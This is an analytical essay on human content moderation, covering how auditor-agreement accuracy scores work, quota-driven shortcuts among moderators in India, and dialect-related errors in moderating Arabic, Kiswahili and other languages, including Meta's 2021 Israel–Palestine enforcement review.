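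Chance has almost no effect on the site's overall score. If 1,000 moderators each had 55 audits, the weekly figure would be based on 55,000 decisions, and its typical sampling error would be only about a tenth of a percentage point. A score of 92 therefore reflects real disagreement between moderators and auditors, about the action or the reason, in about one case in twelve.

Facebook set a higher target, 98 per cent, for Cognizant's site in Tampa, Florida. The site regularly missed it, according to Creative Loafing Tampa Bay, a local newspaper that summarised a second Verge investigation. If Tampa also audited 55 decisions per moderator a week, a moderator with one disagreement would score 98.2 per cent and pass, but a second disagreement would mean failure. Even a moderator whose true accuracy was 98 per cent would then miss the target in about 30 per cent of weeks. Newton (2019) reported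 in *A Facebook content moderation vendor is quitting the business* that Cognizant announced that October that it would leave content moderation altogether.

### Agreement and correctness

Miguel had a more basic objection, which was that the accuracy score was fake. "Accuracy is only judged by agreement," he told Newton. If he and the auditor both allowed an obvious sale of heroin, Cognizant would count the decision as correct.

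The accuracy score partly reflects whether moderators' decisions are right. Two people who know the rulebook and read a post carefully will usually agree because they are both right, and a careless moderator will usually lose points. But the score can be well above or well below the share of decisions that are right.

Two sites can have the same score for agreement with auditors even if moderators at one are right much more often. If moderators and auditors are each right 96 per cent of the time on a simple choice between removing a post and leaving it up, and their mistakes are unrelated, they will both be right in 92.2 per cent of cases and both wrong in 0.2 per cent, so the moderators will score about 92. At another site, moderators and auditors might make the same mistake on ten posts out of 100 because the same trainer taught them both, while the moderators alone are wrong on another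 eight. Those moderators would also score 92, although they were right on only 82 posts.

A moderator scores well by predicting the auditor's decision. On an ordinary post, the best prediction is whatever the rule says, so the score encourages moderators to follow the rules. But if a moderator knows that the rule requires removal and that the QAs on his shift leave such posts up, he loses a point by following the rule and keeps it by repeating their mistake. None of Newton's interviewees describes doing this deliberately, so it is an inference from how the scoring worked. The same incentive would apply to preference raters if a developer kept only those who agreed with its own answers.

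The auditor's decision is harder to predict because moderators must also select the right reason. If a post contains both a slur and a threat, and the rulebook doesn't rank the two offences, a moderator may be sure that the post should come down but still have to guess which rule the auditor will choose.

Quality specialists have methods that address part of this problem. TSPA's *Content Moderation Quality Assurance*, a guide from a professional association for people who run moderation, describes Cognizant's kind of sampling as common. It also describes reverse sampling, in which a company puts posts it has already judged into the ordinary queue, where they look like any others. This could have exposed Miguel's heroin example, because someone away from the moderation floor could settle the answer beforehand. Reverse sampling still measures agreement with a person, but one chosen more carefully.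 The guide warns that older examples may not resemble what moderators are now seeing.

TSPA also separates errors that the Phoenix score combined. A false positive is an action against an innocent post, and a false negative is a failure to act on a harmful one. A "wrong selection" is the wrong action or policy, and a technical error occurs when, for instance, software fails to carry out a correct decision. As Newton describes the scoring in Phoenix, missing a credible threat apparently lowered a moderator's score no more than removing it under the wrong heading. If so, the score gave moderators no reason to take extra care where a mistake would do the most harm.

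Meta applies the same principle to its newer software. According to its *Transforming content enforcement with AI*, Meta compares the software's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers before using it. These reviewers are probably better judges than a contractor paid an extra dollar an hour, but if they and the software make the same mistake, the software's decision will still be scored as correct.

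### Leaving up a post he found offensive

Miguel left up a post that read "Autistic people should be sterilized". It seemed offensive to him, but he left it up because he understood the policy to protect characteristics such as race and gender, but not autism. He would have removed "Men should be sterilized".

This is one of the clearest examples of the instrument view in the moderation literature. Miguel understood the post and found it vile, but the rule required him to leave it up, and he did. If he had removed it because of his opinion, he would have been deliberately breaking the rule, and an auditor who shared his understanding of the policy would have marked him wrong. The user's right to post it and autistic people's exposure to it depended on the list of protected characteristics, not on Miguel's opinion.

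It is less clear that the score made Miguel leave the post up. Facebook audited only about one decision in 27, so a moderator who broke the rules once a week on a matter of conscience could expect an auditor to see it roughly twice a year, which would have little effect on his score. A moderator who did it thirty times a week would lose about one extra point in a typical week, which could put someone already close to the target below it. Auditing at this rate puts much more pressure on habits than on single acts. Newton describes Miguel as diligent even about policies that made no sense to him, and says every moderator he spoke to took great pride in the work, so Miguel may well have left the post up because he thought that was the job.

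The example relies on one man's account of his own behaviour, and it assumes that he understood the policy correctly. If Facebook's policy team thought its rules did protect autistic people, Miguel was obeying a rule that existed only in Phoenix. The score would reflect this only if a QA, or a Facebook employee checking that QA, understood the policy differently from Miguel.

TSPA lists policy that doesn't match a company's goals as a common cause of bad decisions, particularly when the company enforces the policy rigidly or simplifies it too much. One example may be a post that called for the sterilisation of a group of people and was left up because of which group it was. The Phoenix audit had no category for decisions that were bad because of the policy. A moderator who thought the rule was wrong could follow it or lose a point, and Facebook wouldn't learn what he thought either way.

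### One wrong call in ten

Phoenix's accuracy doesn't seem to have been unusually low. In a November 2018 note, Zuckerberg wrote that Facebook's reviewers made the wrong call in more than one case in ten, depending on the type of content. They reviewed more than two million pieces of content a day. Facebook later sent the note to a Dutch working group on misinformation (Facebook, 2020).

Zuckerberg added that the vast majority of mistakes came from misapplying the nuances of the policies, not from disagreement about what the policies should be. Audits like the ones in Phoenix can't establish that, because auditors check only whether moderators applied the policy correctly, so every mistake they find is a mistake in applying it. They don't count harmful decisions that correctly follow a bad policy. Zuckerberg may have had other evidence, but he gives none in his note.

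Barrett calculated that if moderators reviewed three million posts a day and got 10 per cent wrong, they would make 300,000 mistakes a day. With Zuckerberg's figure of two million posts, the total would be 200,000. Both results are rough, since "depending on the type of content" could mean that the rate exceeded 10 per cent only in difficult categories such as hate speech. The three million figure was also a count of posts that users and software flagged, and Barrett had to assume that moderators reviewed them all. Neither total separates harmless posts that were removed from harmful posts that were left up.

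Counts of this kind grow with the platform. Meta told the Oversight Board, an independent body set up to review the company's decisions, that it was making about 100 million attempts to enforce its rules every day. An error rate of 1 per cent would mean a million mistakes a day.

The choice of denominator can make the same mistakes look common or rare. Meta's precision of about 90 per cent in late 2025 means that roughly one removal in ten was wrong. As a share of everything published, wrongful removals came to fewer than one piece in 1,000, according to Meta's figures in The Post Millennial's *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement mistakes*. The second figure is low mainly because Meta takes no action on most of what people publish, and it would fall further if users published more harmless posts.

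### Error rates and single decisions

Some legal scholars see numbers this large as a reason to stop judging moderation case by case. Douek (2021) argues in *Governing Online Speech* that some error is inevitable, so the useful questions are what error rate is reasonable and which kind of error to prefer.

Her opening example is Facebook's March 2020 ban on advertisements for medical face masks, which was meant to stop people from exploiting the pandemic. A month later, Facebook's automated systems were hampering volunteers who sewed masks for medical workers, while scammers' mask advertisements were still getting through. Making the filter stricter or looser would have reduced one of these errors but increased the other. One wrongly blocked volunteer is therefore weak evidence about whether Facebook set the filter well, because even a good setting would block some volunteers.

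Douek points out that no legal system guarantees accurate decisions, and that burdens of proof determine which side bears more of the errors. American free speech doctrine allows a good deal of harmful speech to avoid silencing protected speech. She wants platforms to weigh the harms on both sides and be candid about the resulting error rates. She thinks splitting large platforms into smaller ones would not remove the problem, because people would still post as much in total.

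Zuckerberg openly made this kind of choice when he raised the thresholds of Meta's filters in January 2025. He said the trade-off meant "we're going to catch less bad stuff" but also take down fewer innocent people's posts, according to the transcript in Tech Policy Press' *Mark Zuckerberg Announces Major Changes to Meta's Content Moderation Policies and Operations*. Whether he chose well depends on how much harm the extra bad posts do, which he didn't estimate.

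In *Content Moderation as Systems Thinking*, Douek (2022) concluded that lawmakers should rely less on correcting individual errors and look instead at the decisions a platform makes before any case arises, such as how it designs its review process.

The Phoenix evidence supports her on this point. If 1,000 moderators each made 1,500 decisions a week and auditors would have disputed 8 per cent of them, there were 120,000 disputable decisions a week, of which the auditors would have found about 4,400. Correcting those one at a time, or firing the people who made them, would leave nearly all the rest in place. Fixing the order in which Workplace displayed its posts might have kept hundreds of moderators from making the same mistake.

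Kate Klonick, the law professor who commented on Meta's leaked rules in 2025, replied to Douek in *Of Systems Thinking and Straw Men* (2023). She wrote that scholars had been describing moderation as a complex system for years, and that none of the works Douek cited described it as narrowly as Douek claimed. She also argued that individual decisions are essential parts of any such system. A reasonable overall error rate does not help a user whose account a platform has wrongly closed. If lawmakers treat the systemic and individual approaches as alternatives, users could lose protections that advocates had worked hard to win, such as the right to appeal.

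Relying on error rates is also difficult because counting errors requires knowing the right answer, and Douek herself writes that most, if not all, of the questions involved in writing rules for online speech have no "right" answer. She can reply that once a company has adopted a rule, there is a right answer about what it requires, even if the rule itself is open to argument. This is true of a great many posts, such as a plain advertisement for heroin under a ban on selling it.

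The score is much harder to interpret for posts on which well-trained people disagree about what the rule requires. Suppose that 60 per cent of experienced reviewers would remove a certain kind of sarcastic post and 40 per cent would leave it up. If a moderator and an auditor drawn from this group judge such posts independently, they will agree only 52 per cent of the time, and the auditor will mark the moderator wrong the rest of the time. If such posts make up a tenth of the queue and reviewers agree on 97 per cent of everything else, the site will score about 92.5 per cent, close to what Phoenix scored, even if all its moderators are competent.

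It is not known how much of the disagreement in Phoenix was of this kind. Facebook could have estimated it by having several auditors review the same posts independently. If the auditors agreed with one another 99 per cent of the time, the moderators were falling short, but if they agreed only 92 per cent of the time, moderators had to agree with auditors more often than auditors agreed among themselves to meet the 95 per cent target.

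Even if auditors agreed with every moderation decision, the accuracy score would not show when a rule was wrong. Newton mentions a moderator who removed a post quoting the Declaration of Independence. The post included Thomas Jefferson's phrase "Indian savages", which Facebook's guidelines prohibited. An auditor following the guidelines strictly would have agreed with the removal, and the accuracy score would have gone up. Facebook granted Jefferson an exemption after people criticised the removal.

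## Moderators in India working under quotas

Many moderators in India have both a quota and an accuracy target, whereas Miguel, the moderator in Phoenix, had only an accuracy target. For *To let content be or not be*, Chatterjee, Gupta and Thomas (2025) interviewed 16 moderators in India about how they decide what stays on a platform, and watched some of them work by screen share. They found that the moderators' terms of employment influenced their decisions, as did the platforms' rules.

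Sixteen interviews are too few to show how common a habit is, and each of the clearest examples comes from a single moderator. But screen-sharing makes those examples more credible. A moderator who knows a researcher is watching has reason to be more careful than usual, so any shortcut she still takes is probably part of her normal work.

The article treats moderation as sensemaking, a term from organisation studies for how people turn a confusing situation into one they can act on. Moderators recognised patterns, relied on their own perceptions and on knowledge they shared with colleagues, and looked for ways to work faster. Chatterjee and colleagues concluded that the resulting decisions were "plausibility driven rather than consistency driven". A plausible decision is roughly one that a moderator could defend to a supervisor, while a consistent decision is the one every other moderator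 would make about the same post.

### Targets and contracts

Moderators in the study routinely had about 1,500 items to review in an eight-hour shift, with 15 to 20 seconds for each, Chatterjee said in the University of Queensland's *Judgement call* (2025). Miguel made about 1,500 decisions in a week, though the two workloads aren't strictly comparable because an item may be a username in one queue and a video in another. The accuracy target in India was still no lower than Phoenix's 95 per cent. *Hard labour conditions of online moderators directly affect how well the internet is policed* (2025), the researchers' summary for The Conversation, puts it at 95 per cent or more.

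Figures vary across the global industry. IHRB's *Content moderation is a new factory floor of exploitation* (2025) reports that one worker told the labour rights group Equidem of reviewing 700 to 1,000 cases a shift, with 7 to 12 seconds for each. At 12 seconds per case, 1,000 cases would take only three hours and 20 minutes, so those seconds probably cover only the decision and not a moderator's other work during the shift.

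The pressure starts with the service level agreements that platforms sign with Indian outsourcing firms, which Sana Ahmad describes in *Who moderates my social media?* (2023). An agreement usually covers one project and sets measurable standards, such as how much content the supplier must process and how quickly. The platform controls the policies, training and software standards, while the supplier manages the moderators' wages, leave and conflicts at work. Ahmad interviewed 35 people in early 2019, including nine moderators and six managers at suppliers, but no international platforms took part, so her account of these contracts lacks their perspective.

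Each moderator gets a monthly target, which depends on the queue, the type of content and the size of the team. Moderators who miss it first receive formal warnings, then move to simpler work, and finally lose their jobs, with a notice period of one to three months without the usual wages. Many are new graduates in their first job, attracted by the suppliers' famous clients. Their job titles may not mention moderation, since suppliers call them system analysts or process executives, according to Sana Ahmad, who cites her earlier chapter, *Moderating in Obscurity* (Ahmad and Krzywdzinski, 2022). Those who see no future at the supplier and little chance of a job at the platform try to build a career by moving between moderation employers.

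Managers can see immediately who is slow. GIZ (2026), the German development agency, reports that systems in South Asia and elsewhere record data workers' keystrokes, errors and productivity in real time.

The contract also determines what a moderator may do with a post. Some contracts let her delete it and even ban the user, while under others she only labels it with the relevant policy, and a quality analyst or team leader may make the final decision. In her dissertation, *Ground Control*, Sana Ahmad (2023) concluded that technology firms directly control the outsourced work and that it is so standardised that moderators have little discretion.

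A company can control the pace of work closely without controlling how a moderator reaches each decision, so this need not conflict with what Chatterjee and colleagues saw. A moderator who can't apply the whole rulebook in 19 seconds has to choose which parts to apply. Neither the rulebook nor the contract gives her that choice. She has to make it because the platform asks for more care in the rulebook than it pays for in the contract.

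### Three ways of saving time

One of the moderators, a 28-year-old woman, reviewed audio for an Indian social media platform. She needed four steps to de-rank content, which makes it less visible without removing it, but two to remove a post or end a live stream. She said she would never recommend de-ranking because of the time it took, and she skipped content that the platform had flagged for de-ranking. Chatterjee and colleagues report that, as a result, impersonations and similar content often stayed up until another moderator intervened.

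According to the university's account, moderators on some platforms took a different shortcut. They were more likely to remove problematic content altogether, because removal took fewer steps than de-ranking. Both shortcuts save time, but this one removes an impersonator's account that the other would leave fully visible.

Either way, the moderator departs from the rule because she is short of time. Suppose each step takes four seconds and one item in ten should be de-ranked. On a shift of 1,500 items, de-ranking those 150 instead of removing them would take an extra 20 minutes, in which she could review about 60 other items. Skipping them saves more time and may also be safer for her, because an auditor who samples completed decisions won't see the items she skipped.

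The audio moderator gave time as the reason for her decision, and nothing she said suggests that she thought impersonators deserved a full audience. Her decision therefore reflected the terms of her employment rather than her values. Whoever designed the four-step menu probably had more influence on the outcome than she did.

Another moderator checked text and images with software that highlighted suspect words in yellow. Her supervisor told her to make sure none remained on a profile, and the researchers watched her remove them without considering the context. The tools are supposed to flag words for a person who can judge the context, such as whether an offensive word is part of a joke.

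If the platform's rule required the moderator to consider context, she didn't follow it. But she was obeying her supervisor, much as moderators in Phoenix obeyed a team leader's rule about choking. The supervisor needed the work done quickly, and the moderator had a job to keep. She added almost nothing, because the software had in effect decided the case and she skipped the reading that platforms hire people to do. The platform may really have wanted every listed word off its profiles, in which case she applied its policy exactly, though it would then be hard to see why it paid a person to do this.

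More time might not have helped her much. Moderators' queue software often shows a post without the conversation around it, so a moderator may be unable to tell a joke from an attack however long she looks. If the platform then trains a classifier on her deletions, the classifier will relearn the old word list from what look like human judgments.

Over time, moderators also reduced their platforms' long guidelines to personal lists of dos and don'ts, made up of violations that were easy to remember and ethically unambiguous. These lists were closer in length to the single page of guidance that Facebook had expanded, over years, to more than eighty.

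A moderator can meet an accuracy target by checking posts against only a short list of rules. Suppose a fifth of the posts in a queue break some rule, and the rules on her list cover four-fifths of those posts. If she makes no other mistakes, she will wrongly leave up 4 per cent of the queue and score 96 per cent, even if her list omits most of the rulebook.

When a moderator leaves up a post that breaks a rule missing from her list, she departs from that rule, usually without noticing. She may also use the list to decide cases where the written rules are unclear. Lack of time explains why she needs a list, but not fully what she puts on it. Two moderators with the same quota might disagree about what is ethically unambiguous, so that only one of them includes insults about caste.

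Her values can therefore influence her more here than in a choice between two steps and four. Practical considerations still influence her too, such as which violations are most common and which mistakes supervisors notice. Chatterjee and colleagues attribute the habit to insecure employment. One freelance moderator showed them a message telling anyone in her work group who couldn't meet the targets to leave.

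### American complaints about Indian moderators

Americans who worked with Indian moderators have often attributed the moderators' mistakes to Indian culture. Sabrina Ahmad's essay *Don't Blame Your Indian Content Moderator*, which the Oxford Internet Institute (2019) also published, discusses several of these complaints. Some of the people Roberts interviewed called the cultural difference "such a disaster" that they had to cancel the outsourcing. American moderation firms tried to profit from this reputation, with slogans such as "Outsource to Iowa. Not India."

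In 2016 an American who had moderated for YouTube complained that the company's Indian team had wrongly allowed a video of schoolboys fighting. YouTube's guidelines at the time prohibited footage of minors fighting, but the Indian moderators saw the boys as adults.

If that is what happened, the Indian team followed YouTube's rule as written, rather than replacing it with their own, when they left the video up because they believed the people in it were adults. Assuming the American was right about the boys' ages, the team's mistake was to think the boys were older. That mistake isn't evidence of what the moderators thought about showing children fighting.

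Culture could still have contributed to the misreading, for example if the boys wore clothes that people associate with school in one country but not in another. A quota could also have contributed if the moderators watched only a few seconds. The rule was also harder to apply than it looks, because nobody can see a person's age. Willner might have told moderators to look for a school uniform or a classroom. Sabrina Ahmad gives only the American's side of the story, so we can't choose among these explanations.

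For sexual content, culture is a more convincing explanation. One of Roberts's interviewees described Indian moderators who repeatedly removed pictures of people in bikinis, even though the guidelines allowed such pictures. An American moderator at a large video streaming platform told Sabrina Ahmad that her company had removed its Indian team. She gave the example of clothed women whom the team found too sexual.

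If the guidelines listed bikinis as acceptable, these moderators did not follow them. If the guidelines used a term such as "sexually suggestive" without defining it, the moderators judged the pictures by their own norms, as Facebook's team in India did when it removed photos of kissing. In either case their own values probably influenced the decision, but the same cannot be said of the yellow highlights.

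Sabrina Ahmad spent a year interviewing Indian moderators, executives at Indian moderation firms and American policy specialists, and concluded that allegations of cultural bias were largely unsupported. One executive described a strict three-week training course that covered the client's culture. A moderator mentioned 80 to 90 pages of guidelines and a daily quality report. Her strongest point is that critics blame India when an Indian moderator makes a mistake, but blame complicated guidelines or poor training when moderators in general disagree about hate speech.

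Sabrina Ahmad is right that the complaints don't establish a cultural cause. American managers would also be more likely to notice mistakes that only the Indian team made than mistakes their own staff shared. But unclear rules alone would tend to make some moderators remove too much and others too little, and they don't explain why one team kept removing the same kind of picture. Ahmad concedes that training sometimes fell short on sexual content. She reports no error rates, and as an executive who sells moderation, she has a reason to praise the training. A fair comparison would give Indian and American moderators the same posts, rules and time per post.

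### Discretion without considered judgment

A decision reflects a moderator's considered judgment if she would stand by it after reading the post in context, with time to think. The audio moderator had discretion in that she could de-rank, remove or skip a post, and apparently nobody stopped her. But someone could have predicted her choice from the number of steps each option took alone, without knowing her opinion of impersonators.

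A platform could test how much the quota changes moderators' decisions by having them judge some of the same posts again, with five minutes for each post and no quota. If they reversed many of their decisions, the time limit had influenced the originals more than their own views had, but if they reversed very few, time pressure would matter less than Chatterjee and colleagues suggest. Interviews and screen-sharing can't settle this, because the researchers saw only what moderators did under the quota.

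In Lipsky's view, a moderator who decides which rules get enforced is making policy, whatever her reasons. If no moderator on a platform ever de-ranks anything, the platform has no de-ranking policy in practice, and a person whose impersonator stays visible is no better off if nobody intended that.

A moderator's values can also become harder to separate from her terms of employment over time. Chatterjee and colleagues found that experienced moderators carry what they learn from one decision into later ones, so a shortcut adopted to meet a target may become the way a moderator sees posts. Employers can influence opinions more directly. Some of the moderators Sana Ahmad interviewed repeated their managers' view that moderators guard the world against harmful content.

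Lipsky's reading is right about the effects, but the audio moderator's shortcuts are not evidence that she, or anyone else, thinks impersonators should stay up. If the platform treated her decisions as a constituent's judgment, it would mostly be mistaking the effects of its own quota for her opinion.

Convictions and shortcuts also need different remedies. A platform that disagreed with its moderators' convictions would have to persuade them, retrain them or hire other people. To deal with shortcuts, Chatterjee and colleagues recommend faster access to the rulebook, a separate queue for each type of violation and a standard number of steps for different actions. They also want platforms to address strict targets and insecure contracts, which would cost more. If each moderator reviewed 750 items a shift instead of 1,500, a platform would need twice as many moderators for the same volume.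 Making de-ranking a two-step action would be much cheaper and, if the audio moderator's explanation was accurate, would have removed her reason for avoiding it.

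## Arabic and other languages under one global rule

The audio moderator in India apparently understood the posts she skipped but didn't have time to deal with them properly. Moderators with enough time can still misunderstand a post. Facebook wanted one set of rules so that the same post would get the same decision everywhere, but a worldwide ban on slurs doesn't specify which words are slurs. The moderator has to know what a word means in the writer's dialect and how the writer is using it.

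*Moderating Kiswahili Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) reports that the Kiswahili word "shoga" can mean "friend" in Tanzania but is more likely to mean "gay" in Kenya. Suppose a Tanzanian woman posts a photo of her neighbour with the caption "my shoga" on a platform that forbids mocking people as gay. A Tanzanian moderator sees a woman greeting a friend and leaves the post up. A Kenyan moderator, who is just as fluent, may think she is mocking the neighbour and remove it. The moderators disagree about what the woman said, even though they agree about the rule. If a Kenyan used the word as abuse, the Tanzanian moderator might mistake it for a friendly greeting and leave it up.

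A separate word list for each country would help with "shoga" if the platform knew where the writer came from. It would help less with phrases that the same speaker uses in different ways. Arabic speakers say "Allah Akbar" ("God is the greatest") in prayer and to express joy, but people also associate the phrase with terrorism. Content creators in North Africa noticed that Instagram instantly hid any comment containing it. A moderator would have to read the conversation to know how the phrase was being used.

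### Arabic posts from any country

The Center for Democracy and Technology (CDT), an American nonprofit, has studied moderation in Maghrebi Arabic, Kiswahili, Tamil and Quechua. CDT (2025) calls these languages "low resource" because developers have little data to train accurate AI models in them.

*Moderating Maghrebi Arabic Content on Social Media* (Elswah, 2024) examines the dialects of Morocco, Algeria and Tunisia, which differ from one another and from the Arabic of Egypt or the Gulf. For example, "qar'a" means a bottle of water in Algeria and a pumpkin in Tunisia. Speakers may switch languages within a sentence, and many write Arabic in Latin letters and numbers.

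Elswah interviewed 14 people in the spring of 2024. Six were current or former moderators at outsourcing firms, six had worked on policy, safety or research at Meta, TikTok, YouTube or Twitter, and two were digital rights advocates. She also held five focus groups and surveyed 111 social media users. About 41 per cent of those surveyed said a platform had removed or restricted something they posted, and most of them thought the reason was political. But users can't tell whether a moderator misread the dialect, software made a mistake or the rule did prohibit the post, so the survey is better evidence of distrust than of its causes.

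The interviews help explain how mistakes happened. Applicants needed moderate English and had to pass interviews with a recruiter and a psychologist. After about a month of training, they took tests on the platform's policies and on Arabic dialects. They could then receive posts from any Arab country, whatever dialect they spoke. Moderators at both Meta and TikTok said this often caused errors. One thought most mistakes came from not understanding the language, and said people carried on as if they were doing well.

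Elswah had no error rates to check this against, and moderators may blame mistakes on how their employer assigns posts rather than on their own carelessness. Still, a Tunisian probably doesn't understand Yemeni slang as well as a Yemeni does. Time pressure probably made the problem worse. One TikTok moderator reviewed about 170 videos a day and had between 20 seconds and a minute to decide on each, which left little time to look up an unfamiliar word.

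These mistakes come from misreading the post, as when a moderator doesn't recognise a Moroccan insult. The removals of bikini pictures that Americans complained about in India came from moderators judging the pictures by their own norms.

### Local rules without local moderators

Meta, X and YouTube applied broadly the same policies everywhere, though Meta kept a separate slur list for each country. One former policy employee told Elswah that a single set of policies was simpler to run. Others said it kept governments from writing the rules.

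TikTok adapted some of its rules to each region. It divided the Middle East and North Africa into three regions, each with its own slur list, policies and cultural rules. Showing a woman in short sleeves was unacceptable in the region that included the Gulf, Sudan and Yemen, but acceptable in Egypt and Tunisia.

Moderators struggled to learn several regions' policies at once. They also found the policies so unclear that experienced moderators wrote a list of interpretations for new colleagues, filling gaps TikTok had left. TikTok later merged two regions, including the one that objected to short sleeves. Elswah doesn't report which rule on sleeves applied after that.

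A company can adopt local rules without hiring local people to apply them. A Moroccan moderator can see whether a woman in a Saudi video is wearing short sleeves without understanding what she says. Willner's "orange hats" approach works well for rules like this, even when they reflect the customs of a place the moderator has never visited, though it works badly for slurs.

Elswah interviewed 23 moderators, content creators and digital rights advocates and surveyed 143 social media users in Kenya and Tanzania. She found that three companies combined rules and moderators in different ways.

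| Platform | Rules | Who moderated Kiswahili posts |
|---|---|---|
| Meta | The same everywhere | Kenyans, who also reviewed English posts from around the world |
| TikTok | Some varied by country | Mostly Kenyans, who reviewed only East African posts |
| JamiiForums, a Tanzanian platform | Followed each country's norms and context | People from each country, who reviewed posts from their own country |

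One former Meta moderator in Kenya described handling posts from Norway because they were in English. A TikTok moderator said that at the start of the project, Kenyan staff had to label khat, a leaf people chew for pleasure, as a drug in posts from Tanzania but not in posts from Kenya, because it is a cash crop there. The Kenyan staff could enforce the Tanzanian standard whether or not they agreed with it.

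Outsourcing firms in Nairobi hired almost no one with ties to Tanzania, so moderators who didn't understand the language in a Tanzanian post had to guess or ask for help. One moderator said the quality analyst, whose job was similar to that of the auditors in Phoenix, was also Kenyan. The analyst would tell moderators to decide the case anyway and discuss it later in training. If the decision was wrong, the moderator's score went down.

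As in Phoenix, a mistake wouldn't lower the score if the moderator and the auditor both made it. Hiring a Tanzanian moderator wouldn't fix this by itself. If she correctly left "my shoga" up and a Kenyan auditor mistook it for an insult, she would lose a point.

JamiiForums avoids the problem by having Rwandans review Rwandan posts and Tanzanians review Tanzanian ones. Digital rights activists praised the results, though Elswah gives no accuracy figures. The approach is expensive and relies more on people than on software. JamiiForums has about three million users a day, and Elswah questions whether much larger platforms could copy its approach.

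Sorting posts by country would also work less well for some other languages. Tamil is spoken in India and Sri Lanka and by diaspora communities in Malaysia, Canada and Britain, among other places (Elswah and Bhatia, 2025, *Moderating Tamil Content on Social Media*). A Tamil post from Toronto might need a moderator who knows Sri Lankan politics. Quechua is a family of languages with 9 to 10 million speakers, and Thakur (2025), in *Moderating Quechua Content on Social Media*, studied three major varieties in Ecuador, Bolivia and Peru. Speaking Quechua may therefore be as weak a qualification for a moderator as speaking Arabic.

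### Israel and Palestine in May 2021

In May 2021, protests over the eviction of Palestinian families in East Jerusalem were followed by Hamas rocket attacks on Israel and Israeli airstrikes on Gaza. Civil society groups complained to Meta that it was restricting Palestinian speech and that antisemitic posts were increasing. The Oversight Board called for an independent examination of whether Meta moderated Arabic and Hebrew without bias. Meta commissioned a review from BSR, a sustainable business consultancy, which published it in September 2022.

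BSR interviewed Meta's staff and people affected by the crisis, and examined internal data and individual cases. It concluded that Meta had both over-enforced and under-enforced its rules in Arabic and Hebrew. Over-enforcement (wrongly removing posts or penalising accounts) was greater in Arabic, per user, while under-enforcement (failing to act on posts that break the rules) was greater in Hebrew. But Meta also left up incitement against Israelis and praise of Hamas, and wrongly restricted some Israeli accounts.

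BSR had no data on how many posts in each language broke the rules, and Meta had no specific measure of under-enforcement. The number of wrong removals per user also depends on how many posts Meta checks. If Meta removed 100 posts for every 10,000 Arabic speakers and 50 for every 10,000 Hebrew speakers, and a tenth of the removals were wrong in each language, moderators would be equally accurate in both, but Arabic speakers would have twice as many wrong removals per user.

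Meta's software flagged Arabic posts at a much higher rate than Hebrew posts. BSR attributed this largely to Meta's rules on terrorist organisations and to Meta having a classifier for hostile speech in Arabic but not in Hebrew. Meta had also lost Hebrew-speaking employees and contract moderators in the weeks before the crisis. Many of the Hebrew posts that wrongly stayed up may never have reached a moderator, so they are weak evidence of how well moderators judged posts.

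BSR suggested that Meta investigate two possible causes of the wrong removals in Arabic. Meta may have sent posts to moderators who didn't understand the dialect, and its classifiers may have made more mistakes in Palestinian Arabic. The two are related, because the classifiers were trained on moderators' decisions and probably reproduced their misreadings. Hebrew moderators had an easier job. Hebrew is more standardised, and because most of its speakers live in Israel, the moderators were likely to know the context too.

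In the clearest single mistake, Meta hid the hashtag #AlAqsa from search results while many people were using it to post about the Al-Aqsa Mosque, one of the holiest sites in Islam, which Israeli police had entered days earlier. A worker in Meta's outsourced services had added the hashtag to a blocklist, using a US Treasury list that included the Al Aqsa Brigade. Anyone who knew the mosque's name and stopped to think about the hashtag could have prevented this. The process also failed, because Meta hadn't required anyone to check the worker's addition.

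BSR found unintentional bias at Meta, meaning neutral-looking policies and practices that affected some people differently, but no evidence of intentional bias. Some of the unintentional bias came from the rules themselves. Meta prohibited praise of Hamas, even for its work as the government in Gaza. A Palestinian moderator who fully understood the dialect would still have had to remove a post thanking a Hamas official for repairing a water pipe.

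### Sending posts to the right moderators

Meta (2022) committed to implementing ten of BSR's 21 recommendations and parts of four others. It said it would assess six and declined one, which was to fund public research on counterterrorism law and social media. It had already launched a Hebrew classifier, and contractors' staff now needed approval from Meta's own experts to block a word. Meta promised only to assess whether it was feasible to send Arabic posts to moderators who understood the dialect.

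A year later, Meta (2023) reported that routing by dialect would make moderation of the most severe Arabic content more precise, based on an internal assessment that included two years of data. This is better evidence than six moderators' recollections, especially since Meta had little to gain from finding its simpler arrangement worse. But Meta didn't say by how much precision would improve. The work was still unfinished when Meta (2024) published its next update, though it said it had routed Arabic posts more appropriately and added Hebrew moderation resources after the Hamas attack of October 2023.

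The new system started in November 2024, more than two years after BSR's report. It detects a post's dialect and gives priority to moderators likely to understand it. Meta (2025) said in its final update that it expected fewer errors, but it published no error rates from before and after the change. Meta counted 16 recommendations as fully implemented, including four it had completed before September 2022 and some it had promised to implement only in part. It also dropped work on measuring how much hate speech targets particular groups, so outsiders can't use such figures to check whether the changes helped.

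ARTICLE 19, a freedom of expression group, complained in *Israel and Palestine* that two years after BSR's report Meta was still removing too much Palestine-related content, while inflammatory speech in Hebrew was "running rampant". The group wrote this at about the time the routing system began, so its complaint can't show whether the system has worked.

Elswah recommended a stricter arrangement, in which moderators would review only posts in their own dialect. That would reduce misreadings but make a sudden crisis harder to handle. In May 2021, the number of cases rose as much as tenfold on peak days. In a hypothetical system with six equally busy dialects and equal-sized teams, a tenfold increase in one dialect's posts would give each of its moderators ten times the usual work if only they could review them. If all six teams shared the posts, each moderator would have only two and a half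 times the usual work, but most would be reading a dialect they know less well. Meta's system avoids a strict limit by giving priority to suitable moderators and adjusting to demand.

### Knowledge or standards

Critics of global moderation often claim both that local moderators know things a distant company doesn't and that they bring their community's standards for what people should be allowed to post. The first claim fits the instrument view, and the second fits the constituent view.

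It helps to ask whether explaining the facts would resolve a disagreement. Once the Kenyan moderator learns that the Tanzanian woman meant "friend", he has no reason under the rule to remove her caption. But a Tunisian moderator who learns that a woman in short sleeves is in Riyadh knows which rule applies and may still think the rule is absurd.

Most of the evidence concerns gaps in knowledge. The dialect errors that moderators described, the lack of Tanzanian staff and Meta's findings on routing all involve people misreading posts, and nobody in those examples disputed the rules. Meta never had a policy of hiding a mosque's name, and it treated the hashtag block as an error once it understood what had happened.

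TikTok's rules on khat and sleeves are evidence that standards differ from place to place, or at least that TikTok thought so. But TikTok wrote those rules, and the Kenyans who labelled khat in Tanzanian posts were applying them. The rules therefore support writing local standards into a rulebook, but not having moderators set those standards.

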